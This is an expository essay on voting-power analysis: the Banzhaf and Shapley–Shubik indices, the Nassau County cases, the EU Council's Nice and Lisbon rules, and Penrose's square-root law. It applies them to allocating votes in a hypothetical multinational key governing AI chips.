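The usual account of Luxembourg as powerless is right about the 12-vote rule, but some Council decisions used a different rule. For certain articles of the older coal and steel treaty, the Merger Treaty (*Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission*) required 12 votes "cast by not less than four members". Luxembourg was therefore critical in one case, when the three large countries voted for a proposal and Belgium and the Netherlands voted against it. This gave Luxembourg a swing probability of 1/32.

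Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973. The amended text in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community* gives Luxembourg two votes out of 58, with a threshold of 41. Luxembourg was therefore critical whenever the other states in favour had 39 or 40 votes. No coalition of the others had exactly 39, but five had 40, including the coalition of the four largest countries. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, but its swing probability rose from zero to 5/256, or about 2 per cent.

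### Nassau County

Banzhaf's own example was the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York. In 1964 the town of Hempstead had two supervisors with 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28 votes, North Hempstead had 21, and Long Beach and Glen Cove had two votes each. Textbooks give the threshold as 58 of the 115 votes.

At that threshold, any two of the three largest holders can pass a measure. North Hempstead's 21 votes could change the result only if the measure's other supporters had between 37 and 57 votes. That can't happen, because one large holder with Long Beach and Glen Cove has at most 35, and two large holders have at least 59. North Hempstead therefore has no power, and neither do Long Beach and Glen Cove.

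The court record casts doubt on the threshold, though. The county charter did not let any town cast more than half of the board's total vote, and Judge Gibson (1970), in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, put Hempstead's share at 49.6 per cent. Hempstead's 62 votes are 53.9 per cent of 115, but exactly 49.6 per cent of 125. The county's total probably still included ten votes that the charter stopped Hempstead from casting. A majority would then have been 63. At 63, Hempstead's two supervisors fall one vote short and any other member can complete their majority, so nobody is powerless. The most famous case of powerless voters in America may therefore rest on a threshold that the county did not use, although this is an inference, because the opinion does not give the threshold.

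Banzhaf's argument still changed the law. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), New York's highest court adopted his standard, which judges a legislator's power by the ability to affect the outcome rather than by the number of votes. Spatt (1993), in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*, quotes the two kinds of plan that the court would strike down. In one, a legislator who represents 60 per cent of the population casts 60 per cent of the votes and so has all the power under majority rule, which is the test for sole control. In the other, a legislator who represents 5 per cent can never cast a decisive vote, which is the test for powerlessness.

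Nassau County answered with a new plan in 1972. Hempstead's supervisors received 35 votes each, Oyster Bay 32, North Hempstead 23, Long Beach three and Glen Cove two, with a threshold of 71 out of 130. Opponents called it a "warmed over version" of the old plan. If the old threshold was 63, they were right, because the two plans have the same winning coalitions. Decisions that needed two-thirds had a threshold of 92, at which North Hempstead's 23 votes gave it the same power as Oyster Bay's 32.

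The plaintiffs in Spatt's case pointed out that the US Supreme Court had since called Banzhaf's method "an unrealistic approach". That criticism does not apply to a finding of no power, because a holder that is never critical has no influence, however likely each coalition is.

### Why more votes can mean less power

If a holder gains votes while the threshold and everyone else's votes stay the same, its swing probability cannot fall. But negotiators rarely change only one number, and when other holders' votes change too, a holder can gain votes and lose power. Game theorists call this the *paradox of redistribution*.

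Suppose states A, B, C and D share ten votes with a threshold of seven:

| | A | B | C | D | D's swing probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/8 |
| After | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/8 |

D's votes have doubled, but its power has fallen by two-thirds. At first, any three states could pass a rule, so D was critical whenever exactly two others signed. Now A has a veto, and A and B can pass a rule on their own, so D is critical only when A and C sign and B refuses.

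Fischer and Schotter proved in 1978 that no weighted voting system with seven or more voters is free of the paradox, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*. In 1980 Dreyer and Schotter found it in a proposed amendment to the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which 38 countries would lose weight but gain power on the Banzhaf index.

Part of the effect can come from the index itself. Suppose five holders have 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes, with a threshold of eight. If the largest gives one vote to the second, the weights become 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. The largest holder's Banzhaf index rises from 9/19 to 1/2, although its swing probability falls from 9/16 to 1/2. It has less influence, but its share of the total is larger because the three small holders have lost all of theirs. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh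 and Vetta, 2022) includes a donation postulate among the conditions that any reasonable measure should meet. A state that appears to gain by giving votes away should check whether its swing probability has also risen.

### Testing a draft allocation

A member can also have a veto that its index barely reflects. De Raaij and colleagues describe Ontario County, New York, which needed voting weights for its 21-member board under several thresholds. For decisions that require three-quarters of the vote, a computer search chose weights to make each member's Banzhaf index match its share of the population. The search gave the town of Victor, which had 14.1 per cent of the population, 26.5 per cent of the weight. The match was almost perfect, but Victor had a veto, because any member with more than 25 per cent of the weight can block a decision. The Banzhaf index assumes that each member is equally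 likely to vote yes or no. Under that assumption, the other members' yes votes seldom come near three-quarters of the weight, so a veto adds little to the measured power.

De Raaij and colleagues propose assuming that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the threshold, here three-quarters. This made undeserved vetoes much rarer in their tests on real counties. But they also prove that, for any supermajority threshold and any such probability, there are cases where a member with a tiny population gets a veto even under the best possible weights. It is therefore safer to look for vetoes directly.

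For a draft key, the checks go in this order:

1. Add together all the votes that one government controls. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, show why: if three equal holders must all sign and one splits its votes between two identities, its combined index rises from 1/3 to 1/2, though it could already block everything.
2. Subtract the threshold from the total. Any holder with more votes than the result has a veto, and one that also reaches the threshold decides alone.
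3. Look for pairs of holders without a veto whose combined votes exceed the same number.
4. Starting with the smallest holder, look for a coalition of the others that falls short by no more than that holder's votes. If there is none, the holder is powerless. Once one holder passes, every larger one does too.
5. Calculate the swing probabilities and the two indices.

If the rule has a second condition, such as a minimum number of signers, the analyst has to check each coalition against both conditions.

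As an invented example, six states share 100 votes and the threshold is 75. A veto takes 26 votes.

| Votes | Veto? | Swing probability | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | yes | 9/32 | 28.1% | 38.3% |
| 25 | no | 7/32 | 21.9% | 18.3% |
| 18 | no | 7/32 | 21.9% | 18.3% |
| 12 | no | 3/32 | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| 10 | no | 3/32 | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| 8 | no | 3/32 | 9.4% | 8.3% |

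Every state has some power. The states with 25 and 18 votes can each block a decision by joining with any other state, even if it isn't the largest. The two have equal power despite the seven-vote difference. The state with 25 would take a risk by giving seven votes to the smallest states, but it has a strong reason to ask for one more, which would give it a veto.

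## What did the Nice and Lisbon rules do to power in the EU Council?

In the Council of the European Union, a minister from each member state votes on EU laws. Most decisions need a qualified majority, and since 2004 the EU has had two rules for reaching one. The Nice rule gave each state a fixed number of votes, as the 1958 rule that left Luxembourg powerless had done. The Lisbon rule replaced it in 2014 and counts states and their populations instead. Researchers have calculated power indices for both, so states designing a chip key can see how each rule distributed power among 27 governments.

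### The Nice rule

EU leaders agreed the Nice rule in December 2000, while preparing to admit up to 12 new members. A proposal needed a set number of weighted votes and the support of a majority of member states. Any government could also ask for a check that the supporters represented at least 62 per cent of the EU's population.

Plechanovová (2003), in *The Treaty of Nice and the Distribution of Votes in the Council*, explains how the rule became complicated. The large states wanted votes that followed population more closely. But with the new weights, a minority of states could sometimes gather enough votes to pass a law. Most governments would not accept that, so they added the requirement that a majority of states vote in favour. The large states still had fewer votes than they wanted, and demanded the population check as an escape clause.

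Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom received 29 votes each, Spain and Poland 27, and the other states between 14 and three. The threshold rose with the number of members:

| Members | Votes needed | Total votes | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 169 | 237 | 71.3% |
| 25 | 232 | 321 | 72.3% |
| 27 | 255 | 345 | 73.9% |

Ten states joined in May 2004, before the rule took effect that November, so the 15-member version never applied.

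The threshold of 255 votes was unclear at first. Leech (2001), in *Fair Reweighting of the Votes in the EU Council of Ministers*, points out that the treaty text gave a threshold of 258 in one place and a blocking minority of 91 votes in another. These figures contradict each other, because a blocking minority of 91 implies a threshold of 255, while a threshold of 258 implies a blocking minority of 88. The Council used 255. A treaty on a chip key could avoid such a contradiction by stating only the threshold and leaving the blocking minority to be calculated from it.

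### Why the extra conditions changed so little

An extra condition has an effect only if some coalition meets all the other conditions but fails that one. With 27 members, this hardly ever happened under the Nice rules.

Under the Nice rules, the 13 largest states had 257 votes, more than the 255 needed, but they were one state short of a majority of the 27 members. Replacing one of the five states that had 12 votes with one of the three that had ten left exactly 255, so 15 other groups of 13 states also had enough votes. No group of 12 did. The requirement for a majority of states therefore blocked only 16 of the 134 million possible coalitions. With a threshold of 258 votes, it would have blocked none.

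The population check stopped a coalition only if the states outside it had more than 38 per cent of the population but no more than 90 votes. The 2006 populations in Leech and Aziz, *The Double Majority Voting Rule of the EU Reform Treaty*, give 17 such coalitions, all without Germany. The population check and the required majority of states together stopped 33 of the roughly 2.7 million coalitions that had enough votes. These counts are simple arithmetic on the published votes and populations, and they fit the published indices. In *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond*, Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter (2014) found that 2.03 per cent of possible coalitions could pass a proposal, both with and without the population check.

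Plechanovová got a similar result for 25 members. She also tested earlier proposals that combined weighted votes with a population threshold of 58 or 60 per cent, and found that each state's power was the same as under the votes alone. She concluded that the negotiators "might have spared themselves time and energy". The votes already rose with population, so a coalition with more than 70 per cent of the votes almost always had at least 60 per cent of the people.

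She warns against generalising from one set of members, though. With 15 states, the seven largest had 168 votes, one short of the threshold, so any coalition that reached it automatically included a majority of states. This was no longer true with 25 states, because the 12 largest could reach the threshold on their own.

Some researchers thought that the population check gave Germany much more power to block. Plechanovová disagreed, because Germany's Banzhaf index was the same as that of the other large states. But an index can leave out something that a government cares about. Any three of the four largest states together had only 87 votes, four short of a blocking minority. But under the population check, Germany could block with any two of France, Italy and the United Kingdom. Those three could not block on their own, because they had only 37 per cent of the population.

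The vote threshold mattered far more than either extra condition. According to Antonakakis and colleagues, 21.9 per cent of all possible coalitions could pass a proposal in the six-member Community of 1958. This share fell to 7.8 per cent with 15 members and 2.0 per cent under Nice with 27. Leech thought the threshold was too high for the Council to be effective. Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, found that the rules for 27 members had "extremely undesirable features".

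The feared paralysis did not happen, and Leech and Aziz cite research from 2006 that found qualified majority voting was working quite well. Part of the explanation may be that the 2.0 per cent figure assumes each state votes as if by coin toss. Antonakakis and colleagues put the chance of a proposal passing at 27.5 per cent under Straffin's homogeneity assumption, in which states tend to agree.

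### The Lisbon rule

Since November 2014, a proposal has needed the support of at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 states with 27 members), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal takes at least four states, so one with 24 supporters passes even if they have less than 65 per cent of the population. Until March 2017, any state could still ask for a vote under the Nice rule.

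Leech and Aziz see administrative simplicity as the main attraction of this double majority. The Nice table covered 27 members, so admitting another meant negotiating new votes. The Lisbon formula needs only the new member's population. Leech and Aziz calculate that decisiveness would fall only from 12.9 to 9.3 per cent in a hypothetical union of 41 states that included Turkey and Russia. Founders of a shared chip key who expect more states to join would benefit from a similar formula.

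A formula can also shift power unexpectedly, because the number of states required is rounded up. Before the United Kingdom left, a proposal needed 16 states out of 28, and now it needs 15 out of 27. Petróczy and Csató cite several studies showing that the United Kingdom's departure mainly favoured the large states. If another state left, a proposal would still need 15 out of 26, and the small states would gain instead.

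### Who gained and who lost

Leech and Aziz calculated swing probabilities under both rules for the same 27 members, including the United Kingdom. The Banzhaf index and Coleman's power to prevent follow from their figures:

| State | Banzhaf index, Nice | Banzhaf index, Lisbon | Swing probability, Nice | Swing probability, Lisbon | Power to prevent, Nice | Power to prevent, Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
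| Germany | 7.8% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 20.0% | 81% | 78% |
| Spain | 7.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 11.3% | 77% | 44% |
| Poland | 7.4% | 5.7% | 3.1% | 9.8% | 77% | 38% |
| Belgium | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 38% | 19% |
| Malta | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 10% | 11% |

Antonakakis and colleagues report a Banzhaf index of 10.2 per cent for Germany under Lisbon, which is lower than the table's figure, and a decisiveness of 16.6 per cent, which is higher. The table's figures are probably more reliable, since Leech and Aziz say theirs closely match an independent calculation in Felsenthal and Machover's *Analysis of QM Rule adopted by the Council of the European Union* (2007).

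The change from the Nice rules to the Lisbon rules raised the Banzhaf power of the four largest and six smallest states, and lowered that of Spain, Poland and most of the states in between. Under Nice, a state's votes rose with its population, but less than proportionally. Belgium had 2.1 per cent of the population and 3.5 per cent of the votes, while Germany had 16.7 per cent of the population and 8.4 per cent of the votes. Lisbon replaced this compromise with two counts, one that weights each state in full proportion to its population and one that treats all states equally. Belgium lost the extra weight Nice had given it in the first count, and it counts no more than Malta in the second.

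However, the small states' gain depends on the index. Varela and Prado-Dominguez (2012), in *Negotiating the Lisbon Treaty*, simulated the change with the Shapley–Shubik index and found that 22 of the 27 states lost power, including small ones. The exceptions were the four largest states and Romania.

The population of a small state like Malta almost never matters, so to be critical Malta has to be the fifteenth state to sign, after exactly 14 others. If each of the other 26 states independently has an even chance of signing, the chance that exactly 14 sign is 14.4 per cent, because most possible coalitions contain about half the states. If the states sign in a random order, Malta is equally likely to come in any position, so its chance of coming fifteenth is 1 in 27, or 3.7 per cent. In either case, the coalition also needs enough population. A small state therefore gets much more power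 from the 15-state requirement if the others decide independently than if they tend to agree.

Changing the voting rule required every government's agreement, so Varela and Prado-Dominguez treat the large losses on the Shapley–Shubik index as a paradox. The lost shares add up to 13.9 per cent of all power, which they consider too much to compensate for from the EU's small budget. The paradox disappears if power is measured by swing probabilities, because every state gains from the move from Nice to Lisbon. Spain and Poland still resisted the change in the negotiations, even though their swing probabilities tripled.

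An earlier draft of the treaty, which required only half of the states and 60 per cent of the population, would have given every state a higher swing probability than the final rule did. Governments still chose the stricter thresholds. Varela and Prado-Dominguez explain this choice with a more elaborate measure, in which states choose among 27 positions on a scale instead of voting yes or no. On that measure, every state gains from the stricter thresholds, and only seven middle-sized states lose from the switch from the Nice rules.

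Coleman's distinction offers a simpler explanation. Under Nice, Poland could have stopped 77 per cent of the coalitions that were able to pass a proposal, but under Lisbon only 38 per cent. Its power to initiate rose from 1.6 to 5.6 per cent. Germany kept nearly all its power to prevent and gained far more power to initiate. Governments that rejected the draft's lower thresholds may have valued blocking more than passing, a preference that swing probabilities do not measure. States bargaining over a chip key are likely to care about blocking at least as much.

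### What happens when the thresholds move?

Petróczy and Csató calculated how power in today's Council would change under other thresholds. They combined every population threshold from 51 to 80 per cent with every state threshold from 11 to 20, and worked out exact Shapley–Shubik indices for all 27 states under each of the 300 resulting rules. They stopped at 80 per cent because a population threshold of 82 per cent would give Germany a veto.

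Under the current rule, the indices are fairly close to population:

| State | Share of population | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.59% | 17.87% |
| France | 15.16% | 13.60% |
| Spain | 10.60% | 9.15% |
| Poland | 8.41% | 6.84% |
| Netherlands | 3.96% | 3.61% |
| Belgium | 2.60% | 2.62% |
| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% |

The 20 smallest states, where only a quarter of EU citizens live, have more power than their share of the population, while the seven largest have less. Poland has the largest shortfall, with an index almost a fifth below its population share.

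Germany almost always gains from a higher population threshold and a lower state threshold, and Malta gains from a higher state threshold. The Netherlands and Romania, each with about 4 per cent of the population, have nearly the same power under every rule.

With the state threshold at 15, Poland's index rises, levels off, rises again and then falls as the population threshold goes up. Petróczy and Csató suspect that this is because a coalition that loses Poland can't replace it with a state of similar size, since the next largest, Romania, has only half as many people. They say that a full explanation needs more research. In the smaller 4-2-1 committee, A's index also rises, from 2/3 to 1, and then falls as the threshold goes from three to five.

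In September 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed that the EU set both voting thresholds at 60 per cent, but did not examine the effect on power. The population threshold would fall slightly and the state threshold would rise slightly. Because 60 per cent of 27 is 16.2, a proposal would need 17 states instead of 15. Petróczy and Csató find that decisiveness would fall from 13.2 to 8.4 per cent. Power would shift strongly towards the small states, and one standard measure of inequality between members would drop by more than two-thirds.

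Decisiveness can rise a good deal without such a shift if both thresholds come down together. A lower population threshold usually weakens the large states and a lower state threshold weakens the small ones, so the two changes partly cancel out. These are the five rules that Petróczy and Csató found to cause the smallest losses, measured as a percentage of the losing state's current index:

| Population threshold | State threshold | Decisiveness | Largest loss |
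|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | Spain, 2.0% |
| 64% | 15 | 14.2% | Poland, 2.5% |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% | Austria, 3.2% |
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | Germany, 3.2% |
| 67% | 16 | 8.8% | Romania, 3.2% |

With thresholds of 61 per cent and 14 states, the number of winning coalitions would grow by more than half, and each state's index would stay within 3.5 per cent of its current value. Petróczy and Csató consider this the best option if decisiveness must not fall. Their indices do not measure how often each state could still block a proposal. Most states could probably do so less often, since more coalitions could win without them, and the governments that rejected lower thresholds before might well object again.

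Other combinations of thresholds are harder to defend. If the population threshold is high and only 11 or 12 states have to agree, power is distributed more unequally than population, which defeats the purpose of counting states. Some rules would also have fewer supporters than a rule with slightly different thresholds. Compared with the current rule, requiring 63 per cent of the population and 14 states would benefit seven states with 75 per cent of the population, while requiring 62 per cent and 14 states would benefit 12 states with 78.5 per cent.

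None of the 300 rules makes decisions easier while also giving more power to most states and most citizens. Only two rules benefit both majorities, and they are extreme, with population thresholds of 79 and 80 per cent and state thresholds of 19 and 20. Founders of a shared key who adopt a double majority are therefore likely to have trouble loosening it later.

### The four-state clause

The requirement that at least four states oppose a proposal matters only when exactly three states with more than 35 per cent of the population oppose it. Petróczy and Csató count 21 such groups, compared with more than 67 million coalitions that can block. Based on their population figures, 19 of the 21 groups include Germany. The other two consist of France, Italy and either Spain or Poland.

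The clause removes 19 of Germany's swings, because those coalitions of 24 other states now win without Germany. It adds two swings in coalitions where Germany is one of the 24 members. The net loss of 17, out of 67 million possible swings, is too small to show in a table of swing probabilities.

The Shapley–Shubik index changes more, because it gives much more weight to coalitions that nearly everyone has joined. Applying its formula to the 21 groups lowers Germany's index by 0.21 percentage points, to 17.66 per cent, and raises Malta's by 0.03. Petróczy and Csató leave the clause out, citing an earlier finding that its effects amount to "rounding errors". The omission is reasonable for comparing rules, since much of the error cancels out. But Germany's loss is 1.2 per cent of its index, not so far below the 2.0 per cent that Spain would lose under the 61 per cent rule.

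The clause makes it harder for large states to block a proposal. Germany and France could otherwise do so with any one of 14 other states, the smallest of them Denmark, but the clause requires them to find a fourth state. Any state will do, even Malta, but it can ask for something in return. Under Nice, the population check had allowed Germany to block with two partners. Germany lost that ability at Lisbon, even though its indices rose.

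### Adding a second condition to a chip key

The invented six-state key from the previous section, with 100 votes and a threshold of 75, illustrates on a small scale what similar conditions would do. The table gives each state's swing probability under the votes alone and under three added conditions.

| | 75 votes only | 75 votes and at least four signers | 75 votes and at least five signers | 75 votes or any five signers |
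|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with 27 votes | 9/32 | 9/32 | 6/32 | 8/32 |
| States with 25 and 18 | 7/32 | 7/32 | 4/32 | 8/32 |
| States with 12, 10 and 8 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 4/32 | 4/32 |
| Decisiveness | 9/64 | 9/64 | 6/64 | 10/64 |

Requiring at least four signers changes nothing, because the three largest states together have only 70 votes. The rule would still have to be negotiated, explained and programmed into the chips. Negotiators can check whether such a rule is redundant by counting how many of the largest holders it takes to reach the vote threshold.

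Requiring five signers makes all five states equally powerful. The three smallest gain power, while the states with 25 and 18 votes lose almost half of theirs. A small state might prefer this rule to a few extra votes.

Like the EU's four-state clause, the rule in the last column stops any single state from blocking. It changes the result for only one coalition, the five states other than the largest. The largest state loses its veto, although its swing probability falls only from 9/32 to 8/32.

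A double majority for a real key might count both the number of states in favour and their share of the world's AI chips. The state with the most chips would have its full weight in the chip count, and the smallest would be equal to it in the count of states. A middle-sized state with a modest number of chips would do poorly in both, like Belgium under Lisbon, and would probably do better under a single table of votes that favours middle-sized states. It should also calculate its power at every threshold under discussion, because raising the threshold can first increase its power and then reduce it, as with Poland.

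A side agreement to the Lisbon Treaty lets a group of states too small to block a decision ask for more talks. Since 2017, the group has needed only 55 per cent of a blocking minority, which is about 19.3 per cent of the population or eight states. Antonakakis and colleagues say the delay is arguably around three months. That is a nuisance in the Council, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip's rules might expire after three months, so the same right to delay, applied to a chip key, could come close to a veto.

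Under the other rule, which applies to some penalties on euro-area governments that break budget rules, a proposal takes effect unless a qualified majority votes against it. Antonakakis and colleagues calculate that, with the Nice votes, this rule let a penalty pass with 57 of 213 votes, compared with 157 under the ordinary rule. States could likewise set a threshold of about a quarter of the votes for extending a chip's current rules and keep a high threshold for new ones.

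## Should weights follow the square root of population?

Under the Nice rule, a state's votes rose more slowly than its population, while the Lisbon rule counts every person equally. In 1946, when governments were setting up the United Nations, Lionel Penrose argued that a state's power should grow with the square root of its population, so a state with 100 times as many people as another should have ten times as much power. Citizens of every state would then have the same influence on the final decision.

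Equal-sized districts would make such a formula unnecessary. But *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) points out that sovereign countries are unlikely to let anyone divide them up that way, so somebody has to choose weights.

### Penrose's law

Penrose imagined that the citizens of each state vote yes or no on a proposal, and that the state's delegate then casts all the state's votes for the side that won at home. A citizen affects the outcome only if their vote decides the result at home and the state's votes are critical in the council. The citizen's influence is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

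Suppose a state has *N* voters, where *N* is odd, and write 2*j* for the number of voters other than the citizen in question. The citizen decides the vote if the others split evenly, with *j* on each side. If everyone tosses a coin, all 2²ʲ patterns of votes are equally likely, and (2*j*)! / (*j*!)² of them are even splits. The chance of deciding the vote is therefore:

(2*j*)! / [(*j*!)² × 2²ʲ]

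With five voters, the other four split evenly in six of 16 patterns, so the chance is 3/8. For large numbers, Stirling's formula gives *j*! ≈ √(2π*j*) × (*j*/*e*)ʲ. Substituting this for both factorials gives a chance of about 1/√(π*j*). Since *j* is about half of *N*, the chance is about √(2/(π*N*)). For 101 voters, this approximation gives 7.94 per cent, and the exact figure is 7.96 per cent.

In a state of one million voters, each citizen has a 1 in 1,253 chance of deciding the vote. In a state of 100 million, the chance is 1 in 12,533. The larger state has 100 times as many voters, but each of them has a tenth of the chance, not a hundredth. To make up for this, its delegate needs ten times the swing probability of the smaller state's delegate:

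| Power of the large state's delegate, relative to the small state's | Whose citizens have more influence? |
|---|---|
| the same | the small state's, by a factor of 10 |
| 10 times as much | neither |
| 100 times as much | the large state's, by a factor of 10 |

The law concerns voting power, which is not always proportional to votes. If these two states were the only holders of a chip key, with ten votes and one vote, no threshold would give the larger state exactly ten times the power of the smaller. The larger state would decide everything at thresholds from two to ten, and the two would have equal power at a threshold of one or eleven. With more holders and a suitable threshold, power can be much closer to proportional to votes.

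If people vote by coin toss, the average gap between the two sides also grows with the square root of population. The gap is about 800 votes among a million people and about 8,000 among 100 million, so the larger state's delegate speaks for a net majority only ten times as big. The mathematician Werner Kirsch asked which weights would bring the council's result closest, on average, to the total of all citizens' votes. The answer is to weight each state by its expected majority, according to *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (Grimmett, 2018).

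No weights can guarantee that the council follows the majority of citizens. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) describes a union of two states with 36 million and four million people. If 19 million people in the larger state support a proposal and the other 21 million people in the union oppose it, the proposal passes under weights proportional to population. It also passes under square-root weights of six and two with simple majority rule. Square-root weights make such results less likely on average, as long as citizens vote independently.

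### The Jagiellonian compromise

Życzkowski and Słomczyński, of the Jagiellonian University, turned Penrose's law into a complete voting rule for the EU Council. Each state would have votes in proportion to the square root of its population, and a proposal would need 62 per cent of the votes, with no separate count of states or people. They chose this threshold because it made each state's Banzhaf index almost equal to its share of the votes. The press named the plan the Jagiellonian compromise because it would give the largest states more power than under Nice but less than under the double majority.

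Kirsch and Langner (2010) say in *Invariably suboptimal* that Sweden proposed square-root weights in 2003, but the conference documents that Życzkowski and Słomczyński cite for the proposal date from 2000. In 2004, about 50 scientists supported the Kraków plan in an open letter to EU governments.

Poland officially proposed square-root weights in 2007, when governments were renegotiating the failed EU constitution. It argued that the double majority favoured the largest states and that square-root weights would make citizens equal. The prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, said Poland was "ready to die" for the square root. Poland also had an obvious interest in the plan, which by Kirsch and Langner's figures would have given it a Banzhaf index of 6.4 per cent, higher than under Lisbon but lower than under Nice.

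The June summit in Brussels kept the double majority. No source fully explains why. Kirsch and Langner presume that leaders did not want to replace the voting rule so late in the negotiations. Sozański (2015), a Polish researcher, supported the plan and sent his analyses to politicians during the campaign. He writes in *Voting Games* that EU politicians did not use Penrose's measure and cared more about how easily they could form small blocking minorities. He also doubts that the Polish government wanted to win. Most Poles still preferred the Nice rule, and the summit let it continue for several more years, so he calls the scientists' defeat a victory for Polish diplomacy.

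Leech and Aziz calculated what each rule would mean for individual citizens in the 27-member EU. The table gives a citizen's influence relative to that of a German citizen:

| Citizen of | Nice | Lisbon | Jagiellonian compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| France | 1.14 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Poland | 1.40 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Belgium | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Latvia | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
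| Luxembourg | 2.15 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Malta | 1.73 | 1.94 | 1.00 |

The Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has equal influence, was 0.059 under Nice, 0.080 under Lisbon and 0.00009 under the Jagiellonian compromise. The compromise also kept influence almost perfectly equal in six imagined enlargements, up to a union of 41 states that included Russia. Its decisiveness was 16.3 per cent, compared with 12.9 per cent under Lisbon.

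By the same figures, Germany's swing probability would have stayed at about 20 per cent, and only the four smallest states' probabilities would have fallen. But Germany's power to prevent would have fallen from 78 to 62 per cent, and France, Italy and the United Kingdom would also have found it harder to block proposals. This fits Sozański's account of what politicians cared about. He thought Poland could have offered Germany square-root weights with a higher threshold, about 71 per cent, which would have given Germany opportunities to block similar to those under the double majority.

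Kirsch and Langner asked whether governments could get closer to Penrose's ideal by changing only the thresholds in the existing rules. Under the Lisbon rules, Malta's share of power was 138 per cent above its square-root share. The best thresholds they found, 17 states and 77.5 per cent of the population, still left a largest deviation of 136 per cent and cut the share of possible coalitions able to pass a proposal to about 2 per cent. The Nice rules improved more, but under their best version fewer than 1 per cent of coalitions could pass a proposal. Kirsch and Langner recommended the Jagiellonian compromise with an added requirement that a majority of states agree. That requirement again favours small states, and at the original threshold it would push one state's power 31 per cent away from the ideal.

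### Citizens who vote alike

All these comparisons treat Penrose's law as the standard of fairness, so their validity depends on his assumption that citizens vote independently. If they did, about 95 per cent of results in a country of 100 million voters would fall within 0.01 percentage points of an even split. Real national votes are almost never that close, because people respond to the same news, parties and economic conditions.

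Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Don't Work*, tested the prediction against US and European elections and rejected it. They found that a citizen's chance of deciding an election is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, not 1/√*N*. We should expect this if elections in large places are about as close, in percentage terms, as those in small ones. A citizen of the state with 100 million voters would then be a hundredth as likely to decide an election as a citizen of the state with one million, so the larger state would need 100 times as much power to compensate. Gelman and colleagues conclude that weights proportional to population are "basically fair".

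Grimmett shows that the square-root rule depends heavily on how citizens are assumed to vote. Penrose's law holds if each citizen independently votes yes with probability 1/2. If all *N* citizens share one random probability *p* of voting yes, as in Straffin's homogeneity assumption, each citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote is exactly 1/*N*. If *p* is either 1/3 or 2/3, the chance shrinks exponentially as the state grows. In a country of millions it is practically zero, so giving citizens equal influence means very little.

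When the citizens of a state lean the same way, the expected majority grows in proportion to population, so Kirsch's method gives weights proportional to population rather than to its square root. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) reaches the same result for states whose citizens share a bias.

Another approach asks how well each citizen fares, not how often each one decides. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, look for the rule that gives the union's citizens the highest total benefit, and find that the best weights depend on how citizens' preferences are correlated as well as on population. Beisbart and Bovens (2007) compare this aim with giving every citizen the same expected benefit. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* summarises their results:

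| Citizens within a state | Highest total benefit | Equal benefit for each citizen |
|---|---|---|
| have unrelated interests | square-root weights | square-root weights |
| all have the same interest | proportional weights | equal weights for states |

If everyone in a state wants the same result, equal weights treat citizens of all states equally, because each citizen gets that result exactly as often as the state does. Giving a large state more power would make each of its citizens better off than a citizen of a small one.

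Governments often choose a number, such as a subsidy or an emission limit, rather than vote yes or no. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, model these decisions by placing every citizen's preferred value on a line. Each delegate takes the position of the median citizen at home, and the council adopts the position of its weighted median delegate. If all citizens' preferences are independent, a large state's median citizen is very close to the centre of opinion, so its delegate is often pivotal even without extra votes. Weights proportional to the square root of population then give every citizen equal influence under simple majority rule.

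If opinion differs mainly between countries, large states lose this natural advantage, and their delegates need votes roughly in proportion to population. More precisely, each state's Shapley–Shubik index should be proportional to its population, including when decisions require a supermajority.

Very small differences between countries are enough to change the answer. Suppose citizens' preferences within a country follow a bell curve, and each country's average also shifts at random by about 1 per cent of the spread among its own citizens. Under the formula from Kurz and colleagues, the fair number of votes for a country of 100 million citizens is then about 99 times that for a country of one million. Without the shift, it would be ten times. In the published version, *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017), they call the square-root result fragile.

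### The constitutional defence

Defenders of the square root accept much of this. In *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011) agree that a citizen's power would be proportional to 1/*N* if everyone in a state voted the same way. They reply that correlations vary between issues and change over time, so no other model is an obvious choice for a treaty. They also cite an argument that correlations within countries tend to weaken over time.

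Felsenthal and Machover defended *a priori* power by arguing that a constitutional rule has to outlast today's politics. Kirsch and Langner apply much the same argument to citizens. Weak dependence between voters seems to Kirsch and Langner the most natural starting point, and they say the square-root law still holds if the correlations are not too strong.

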